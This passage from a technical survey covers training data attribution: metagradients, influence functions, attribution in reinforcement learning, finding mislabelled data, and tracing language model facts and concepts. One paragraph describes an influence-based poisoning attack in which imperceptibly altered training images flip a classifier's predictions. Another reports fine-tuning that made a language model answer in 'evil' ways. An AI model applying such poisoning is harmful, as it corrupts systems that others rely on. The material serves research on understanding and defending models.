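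The comparison with the baselines somewhat favors MAGIC, because every retrained model in the test used the same initial parameters and data order, which MAGIC takes into account. TRAK averages over several models to predict the average result of training, so it cannot predict effects specific to one run. Its low score here doesn't measure how well it would predict an average over seeds.

### What subset results imply for single points

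On CIFAR-10, a 1% subset contains 500 images, so the test checks sums of 500 estimates rather than individual ones. But Chen and colleagues show that if effects simply add up, the ordinary correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual points. A near-perfect LDS is therefore good evidence about the estimates for the points that account for most of the variation.

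A high correlation between predicted and actual effects is much weaker evidence of accuracy on small effects than on large ones. Suppose 100 training points each change a loss by 10 units and another 900 each change it by 0.1, with half of each group raising the loss and half lowering it. A method that gets the large effects right and only the signs of the small effects wrong would have a correlation of 0.998, even though it gets the sign wrong for 90% of the points.

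Removing one point is a smaller change than removing 500, so the straight-line approximation should be more accurate, provided training is smooth at that scale. But the effect may be too small to distinguish from rounding errors, and Ilyas and Engstrom did not report retraining without single points. Removing random subsets is also a poor test for redundant data. If fifty documents state the same fact, a random 1% of the data will usually contain at most one of them, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing all fifty.

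### One model or the average over runs

Fixing the randomness changes what the estimate is about. If $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction and $f(w)$ the output of a model trained with an unspecified seed, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[f(w)].$$

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because the data don't determine it. Fixing the seed makes the variance zero, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution, which describes how a particular model would have differed if its own training run had left out the point.

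A single-model method suits someone investigating a mistake by a deployed model. It also requires the original initial parameters, data order and training code, so in practice only the developer can use it. Someone deciding whether to buy a dataset for the next model needs the average effect over runs, because the next model will have a different seed. Averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over enough seeds would also give this, but each seed needs its own training run and metagradient. An accurate average doesn't determine what happened in any one run.

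Even the average can leave out useful information. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. They define a point's influence as the change in that distribution when the point is removed. This change can be measured by the change in its mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

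In a regression with one input, removing one training point shifted the mean prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the mean modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A ranking by average effect would miss this second point, which matters more to someone who wants repeatable training results.

To estimate the new distribution without retraining, one trains several models on the full data, shifts each by its own removal estimate, and compares the shifted models with the originals. For a small network trained to predict concrete strength, the shifted models were closer than the originals to models retrained on a subset. Viewed this way, the LDS tests only the mean of the distribution.

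### Influence functions as the limit of a long run

The same paper uses the unrolled calculation to justify the influence function without assuming that the loss is convex. It follows the calculation forward. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as a point's weight falls. Averaged over batches, each training step updates it by

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

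apart from the factor $1/n$. Once the parameters settle at a minimum, $H$ and the gradient stop changing, and $r_t$ settles where $Hr = \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. That is the linear system behind the influence formula. The update is also LiSSA's recursion, so a long run of gradient descent solves the system as a by-product.

In the four-point regression, the removal estimate for (2,6) converges to the −0.44 that the influence formula gives at the minimum. The estimate is −0.71 after two steps and −0.447 after ten.

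For a general network trained by stochastic gradient descent, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that $r_t$ converges to the influence function at whichever local minimum the run reaches, plus a component along flat directions. The proof needs these conditions:

- The Hessian of the empirical risk and the gradient of the point's loss are bounded and don't change abruptly, and the parameters and $r_t$ stay bounded during training.
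- The learning rate falls towards zero, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, as with $1/t$.
- At the minima, the gradient of the point's loss has no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in every other direction stays above some positive number.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough that its path has a bounded length.

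If the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, $r_t$ diverges instead. The flat component depends on the history of the run and may never converge. It is zero in generalised linear models, and on the concrete data it made almost no difference to the predictions. In that experiment the correlation between unrolled and influence estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates.

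A second theorem derives the influence function differently. It models the trained parameters as a random draw from a distribution that strongly favours low loss. In the limit where only the global minima have any probability, shifting each draw by the influence estimate gives the best first-order match to the distribution of parameters trained without the point. The theorem assumes that every global minimum has the same loss on the removed point.

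These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but they still exclude most language model training, which uses Adam and often stops after one pass over the data. The theorems also cover only small changes in weight, and removing a point entirely can have a very different effect. In the example from the previous section, the losses are $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, and training starts at $(0,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the average loss, removing the second point changes $a$ by −0.33 after ten steps, and the metagradient predicts −0.19. After 100 steps, the true change is −0.50 and the prediction is −0.00015. By then the model fits the second point so well that giving it slightly less weight would make almost no difference, but removing it entirely still would. Differentiating through the run accounts for unfinished training and for the path the run took, but it cannot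 detect the effect of a point that would have had the same effect at a fraction of its weight.

### SOURCE, a cheaper approximation

Between the influence formula and the exact metagradient there is room for a compromise. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as roughly constant within each one. The sum over a segment's steps then has a closed form. For $K$ steps with Hessian $H$, the shift that builds up from a point's gradient $g$ is

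$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\eta H)^k\,\eta g = \big(I - (I-\eta H)^K\big)H^{-1}g.$$

This is the influence formula with an extra factor. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the factor is almost 1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.1 and about 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. Flat directions therefore contribute little, as they do with damping, but the cutoff depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. SOURCE computes the factors with EK-FAC from a few saved checkpoints, so it doesn't have to revisit every step and can reuse the results across queries.

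First-order methods that follow the training path add another layer of approximation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors of these methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They reduced the largest error, which came from the training configuration, by deriving a version for AdamW, the variant of Adam commonly used for language models. The error that remained in the algorithm itself depended mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run. Their analysis did not cover MAGIC.

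### Many queries from a few backward passes

Another way to reduce the computation is to run the exact backward pass fewer times. The pass is linear in its starting vector $\Delta_T$, so if it starts from the sum of two test gradients, it returns the sum of the two sets of scores. Chen and colleagues use this linearity to estimate the scores for $k$ queries from $B$ passes, where $B$ is much smaller than $k$.

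The scores form a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training point. Each backward pass measures a weighted sum of the rows, and the method approximates every row by the closest combination of the measured sums. Finding that combination requires the inner product of each row with each measurement, which one forward pass through training supplies for all the queries at once. MAGE picks which sums to measure so as to minimise the total error in the matrix, while SPELL rescales the rows so that every query counts equally.

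The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data missing.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9, random sums | ResNet-9, SPELL | Language model, random sums | Language model, SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact, one per query) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes therefore gives about half the exact score. Metagradients lose most of their appeal at these budgets, although 0.45 is still well above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom measured for their best baseline on a similar network.

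MAGE shows that a method can have a small overall error and still do badly on the typical query. With 100 passes on ResNet-9, MAGE's error was only 16% of the size of the matrix, but its LDS was 0.34. A few queries have far larger scores than the others, so the overall error mostly reflects how well a method reproduces those few.

### When the derivative overflows

MAGIC's best results come from a short image-training run and from fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch. The training data was an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code. The test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training.

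In the smaller model, the running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, far above the single-precision maximum of about $3\times10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the size of the derivative kept the scores finite but made them inexact, and their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Twelve retrained models per seed are too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none, but they are enough to show that an LDS near MAGIC's earlier results is very unlikely.

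This growth resembles the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues saw between pairs of training runs. A stabilising constant in the optimiser can make training smoother, but values large enough to matter over the full run stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

Shorter windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps, and differentiated through only those steps. The median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. Scores from plain gradient dot products at the starting checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. In the smaller model, with 256 text blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200, and −0.08 at 400. Longer windows also covered more data, and batch size varied in other comparisons, so these results don't give a universal limit on the number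 of steps.

The accurate scores applied only to the training run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, the optimiser or its stabilising constant but kept the same text blocks, the correlation between the rankings before and after the change was between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. A list of the most helpful blocks for one model is therefore almost useless for predicting the most helpful blocks for another. This seriously limits the practical use of single-model attribution.

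Patterns across formats were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and isolated facts appeared at more than twice their expected rate among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average scores were close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after deleting the same number of random blocks. This is partly because the worked examples share the format of the test. The result also shows that the effect of deleting a whole category can be very different from the sum of its members' scores.

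### When removing a point changes the later data

So far, we have assumed that removing a training point leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, where a model acts, receives rewards, learns from them and then acts again. If it had not learned from one experience, it would have behaved differently and collected different data.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of removing an experience, which give the same result when the dataset is fixed. One can replay the run with the later experiences held fixed, or let the altered model collect new ones. Suppose a learner chooses between two levers, and only the first gives a reward. It starts with a probability of 0.5 of choosing the first lever, and each reward raises the log-odds of that choice by 0.5 divided by its current probability.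 If it pulls the first lever twice, it ends with a probability of 0.84. If we cancel the update from the first pull but keep the second pull, it ends at 0.73, a drop of 0.11. If we instead let it choose its second pull afresh, both with and without the first update, the average drop is 0.20, because a learner without the first update is also less likely to get the second reward.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. Rege proves that replaying recorded data cannot in general recover the effect with new data. Replay can do so in special cases, for example when the model affects later data only through action probabilities that are known and are nonzero for every relevant action.

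Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, add this second channel to the unrolled derivative. They study proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience and taking several gradient steps on it. Let $r$ be the current shift in the parameters from down-weighting one experience, and $r_{\text{start}}$ the shift when the current round of data collection began. Each later step updates the shift by

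$$r \leftarrow (I - \eta H)\,r + B\,r_{\text{start}}, \qquad B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla L(x,\theta)\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_{\text{start}})^\top.$$

The first term is the same as before. The second accounts for the change in the probability $P$ of collecting each experience $x$.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training, collecting new data after each removal. For one robot, the LDS was 0.191 without the second term and 0.192 with it. For the other, it was 0.218 either way. TracIn, which uses gradient dot products, scored 0.06 and 0.14. They conclude that the sampling effect is small in this setting, and prove a bound that supports this when learning rates are small and decreasing.

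The experiment is weaker evidence than the near-tie makes it seem. With an LDS of about 0.2, both versions leave most of the variation unexplained, and some of it could come from changes in the data that the second term misses. Two rounds also give those changes little time to build up. Liu and colleagues found that in a lunar landing game, some experiences that looked harmful over a short horizon proved helpful after several more rounds.

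## Using the scores to find faulty data and explain language models

Attribution methods give each training point a number. To turn those numbers into an explanation, an analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the loss on one answer.
2. Score the training points, or a random sample if there are too many.
3. Read the points at both ends of the ranking.
4. Form a hypothesis about what they share.
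5. Remove a batch of points that fits the hypothesis, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number of random points.

The output being explained has to change smoothly with the parameters, which rules out some of the things people most want to explain, such as whether an answer is correct. Correctness has no useful derivative because an answer is either correct or not. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the loss on the model's whole written answer instead. To check this substitute, they removed documents from a fine-tuning set according to their influence and retrained a model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity.

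The reading step depends on human judgement. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that people who look through a few top examples disagree with each other, miss patterns and tend to find what they expect. Mixing the top-ranked points with random ones, without marking which are which, would help with this last tendency.

Some faults are also invisible. Koh and Liang used the derivative of influence with respect to a training image's pixels to attack their dog and fish classifier. The changes were so small that each altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit pixel values. They attacked each test image separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one. The scores might lead an analyst to such an altered image, but looking at it would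 not reveal the fault.

Before the retraining step, a high score means only that, to the extent the approximations are accurate, giving this point slightly more weight would change the chosen output more than giving the same extra weight to most other points. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without the point, or that the property the reader noticed is the one that mattered.

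Retraining without the top-scoring points tests the scores. To test the reader's hypothesis, one can instead retrain without every point that has the shared property, whatever its score. In the hospital case, both methods remove the same points because the four children were the top four, but in a large text corpus the two sets usually differ.

### Mislabelled emails and images

Someone looking for wrong labels may have no particular prediction to explain, so Koh and Liang used each training point as its own test point. The resulting score, called self-influence, estimates how much the loss on a point would rise if the model were trained without it. A mislabelled point usually scores high because the other points don't support its label, so the model fits it only when it is in the training data.

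Koh and Liang tested this on the Enron1 spam dataset, using 4,147 training emails and a logistic regression on the words they contained. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong labels. They compared three orders of checking: highest self-influence first, highest training loss first, and random. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking by self-influence took the fewest checks to find the errors and restore test accuracy. They plotted these results but didn't state how large the advantage over ranking by loss was.

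Loss is the baseline to beat, because ranking by loss needs no Hessian. In logistic regression, the estimated rise in loss is

$$\frac1n\,\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)^2\; x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The first factor after $1/n$ is the square of the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label, and ranking by that probability is the same as ranking by loss. The second factor is large for emails with unusual words. Suppose two emails are mislabelled, so the opposite label is correct. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for an ordinary email whose second factor is 10, and 0.6 for an unusual email whose second factor is 40. The losses are 2.30 and 0.92, so ranking by loss puts the ordinary email first. The products of the two factors are 8.1 and 14.4, so ranking by self-influence puts the unusual email first. This helps because a mislabelled email with rare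 words pulls the model towards its wrong label, which lowers the email's loss and makes the error harder to find by loss.

More recent tests used images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the mislabelled digits in MNIST with less than 1% false positives. If a method flags 90% of mislabelled images and 1% of correctly labelled ones, about nine in ten flagged images are real errors when 10% of labels are wrong, but only about half are when 1% of labels are wrong. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped more with those of correctly labelled images. The paper suggests that this was due to the small training set, the complexity of the model and a Hessian limited to the last layer.

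The Hessian may not matter much for finding mislabelled data. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST and ranked the images by self-influence. Their f-INE method found about 4% more of the errors than influence functions did, but TracIn, which uses only gradient dot products, did as well as f-INE.

A high score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Two MNIST images that Zhu and Cangelosi discuss are labeled 3 but look more like badly written 8s. A person has to decide whether to relabel, delete or keep such images. These experiments also used mostly random errors, which are the easiest kind to find. If someone mislabels every email from one sender, removing any one of them changes little because the rest contain the same error.

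### Language models trained without the evidence

For a language model, it is harder to check whether the top-ranked texts are the right ones, because nobody knows which texts the model learned a given fact from. Sindlinger and colleagues created cases with a known answer by removing sentences before training. They took up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text and used a parser to find the sentences with a particular grammatical pattern. Then they trained one GPT-2 model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.

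Each test item was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept an item only if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model did not, which links the full model's success to the removed sentences. For each item, they took 5 million training sentences and calculated how much more each influenced the correct test sentence than the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the largest difference had the pattern.

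The table gives the results for the largest models. Accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the model preferred the correct sentence, so guessing would give 50%. The last three columns give the share of each method's top-ten sentences that have the pattern, for gradient similarity (which has no curvature correction), TrackStar and K-FAC.

| Correct sentence (incorrect version) | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
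|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars (all cars) | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on the reflexive pronouns, where influence did worst. BM25's score is unsurprising because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, and almost any sentence with "himself" has the pattern. BM25 matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns.

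K-FAC's 30% for reflexives depends partly on how one decides what a model has learned. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the total probability of each sentence, which penalises "himself" because their tokeniser splits it into two tokens. When they adjusted for length, a different set of items qualified and K-FAC's share rose to 46%, but the order of the three methods stayed the same. Analysts also don't usually have an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one. Influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings for the "there" sentences and the "which" questions, but it was not enough for the other two patterns.

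The researchers tested facts using 7,731 relations from a benchmark, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained a further model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They removed sentences that named both entities in a relation, and sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the model trained on openly licensed text, and 26% for the Wikipedia model. BM25 did worse here because, when comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", it searches only for "France".

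Even these figures may be too favourable. The test kept all the sentences about each fact but only about one in forty of the other Wikipedia sentences, so there were far fewer sentences that could outrank the relevant ones than in the full corpus. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, and scores can vary a lot between runs.

### Is indirect evidence a mistake?

Most of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the query, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for reflexives. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, while 19% named both.

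The 66% are not necessarily errors, because the models seemed to learn from such sentences. Removing the sentences about each fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that its training data supported. The model therefore kept most of its accuracy without ever seeing the two entities in one sentence, perhaps because it had learned which answers are common. The scoring was also stricter than the filtering. The removed sentences included some with a single rare entity, which counted as misses even though they may have helped the model learn the fact.

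The filtering experiment also shows that a whole group of sentences mattered, while an influence score estimates the effect of one. If fifty sentences state the same fact, each may have less effect than a sentence that mentions only one of the entities. To settle the question, one would have to remove the top-ranked single-entity sentences, retrain, and compare the result with removing random sentences about the same entities. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences they had chosen in advance, not the ones with the highest scores.

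Chang and colleagues came closer to testing this by training the model for one extra step on each top-ranked Wikipedia sentence. Across 5,415 facts, sentences from TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for sentences from BM25 and 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact. Its top ten included at least one for 77% of facts, compared with 50% for TrackStar.

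Indirect evidence can therefore affect a prediction more than a plain statement. But the comparison favours TrackStar, because a gradient-based score is designed to predict the effect of a small training step. The test also measures what a sentence would add at the end of training, so a sentence that taught the model a fact early on may have little left to add.

When the search covered the C4 web corpus instead, some of the top passages had an indirect but sensible connection to the question. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about someone else called Alemayehu. Other results were noise, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

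The passages were also useful for investigating wrong answers. Of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5% had a supporting passage in the top ten, and many of these were correct alternatives. For example, the benchmark listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor. Removing training data would have been the wrong fix in such cases because the error was in the answer key.

Ruis and colleagues looked at reasoning as well as facts, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when the 5 million documents contained it. Documents that influenced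 the model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 or so most influential documents often included code or formulas for calculating a slope.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures instead of looking up answers. But questions of the same type share wording as well as a method, so the correlation could come from either. The formulas ranked near the top are better evidence, but testing the conclusion directly would require removing them from the pretraining data and retraining.

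The two studies differ on the effect of model size. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew, while Ruis and colleagues found the answer in influential passages less often for the larger model. But only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both Cohere models, so the drop from 55% to 30% may partly reflect different questions. Either way, keyword search is a better starting point for finding the source of a claim, because it takes far less computation and finds more sources.

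### Long texts, short texts and normalisation

The length of a text can distort its rank. A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so long texts usually have large gradients, as do texts that the model predicts badly. TrackStar uses cosine scores, which scale every gradient to the same magnitude. This keeps texts with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it favours very short texts.

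A simple model shows both effects. Suppose each relevant token adds 1 to the gradient in the query's direction, and every other token adds 1 in a direction of its own. The gradient of a text with $m$ relevant tokens and $k$ others then has a dot product of $m$ and a cosine of $m/\sqrt{m^2+k}$ with the query.

| Text | Relevant tokens | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page of 2,000 tokens | 4 | 4 | 0.09 |
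| Paragraph of 100 tokens | 3 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Fragment of 4 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The dot product ranks the long page first, and the cosine ranks the fragment first. Neither ranks the paragraph first, though it may be the most informative of the three.

When Chang and colleagues searched C4 with dot products, they often got long, irrelevant passages. Only 1.5% of facts had a supporting passage in the top ten, compared with 39% when they used cosines. Sindlinger and colleagues also used cosines, and 22% of their top sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Ruis and colleagues avoided differences in length by using documents of exactly 512 tokens.

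Normalising the gradients also means self-influence can't be used to find mislabelled data. The cosine similarity of any gradient with itself is 1, so every training point would have the same self-influence.

Ruis and colleagues divided the documents' scores for each question by the information content of the model's answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, so that they could compare questions with answers of different lengths. This doesn't change the order of the documents for any one question. On this scale, individual documents usually had much less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

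### Explaining a concept instead of a loss

The loss on an answer depends on every word in it, including words unrelated to what the analyst wants to explain. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon that also mentions identity checks and privacy. For this answer, ordinary influence scores pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

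Their alternative is to explain how strongly the model represents a concept. Let $a(x,\theta)$ be the activations, the numbers that one layer of the model produces for a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in which they move when the text expresses the concept, such as "evil". The output to explain is $f_v(x,\theta) = v^\top a(x,\theta)$, and the removal estimate becomes

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f_v(x,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

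The estimate is negative when removing $z$ would weaken the concept, so the points with the most negative estimates promote it most. For the revenge question, this target identified training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the method, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on four datasets. Half of each dataset consisted of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They removed the examples with the strongest estimated effect on "evil", retrained the model, and had another language model rate its answers. On all four datasets, removing examples chosen by concept lowered the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence.

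A much faster method skips the gradients and measures how far each training example's activations point in the direction $v$. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while concept influence took 1,170 seconds. However, it measures whether an example expresses the concept, not whether training on it would change the model. It worked well for harmful opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed on incorrect mathematics solutions, which can make a model behave worse without sounding evil.

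The advantage of concept influence was less clear on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2-7B, on conversations written by volunteers. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its rating for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then trained on only the examples each method ranked safest. With small selections, concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. The fast method did best. Training on the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same score of 67 as the full dataset, with a rating for evil of 0.8.
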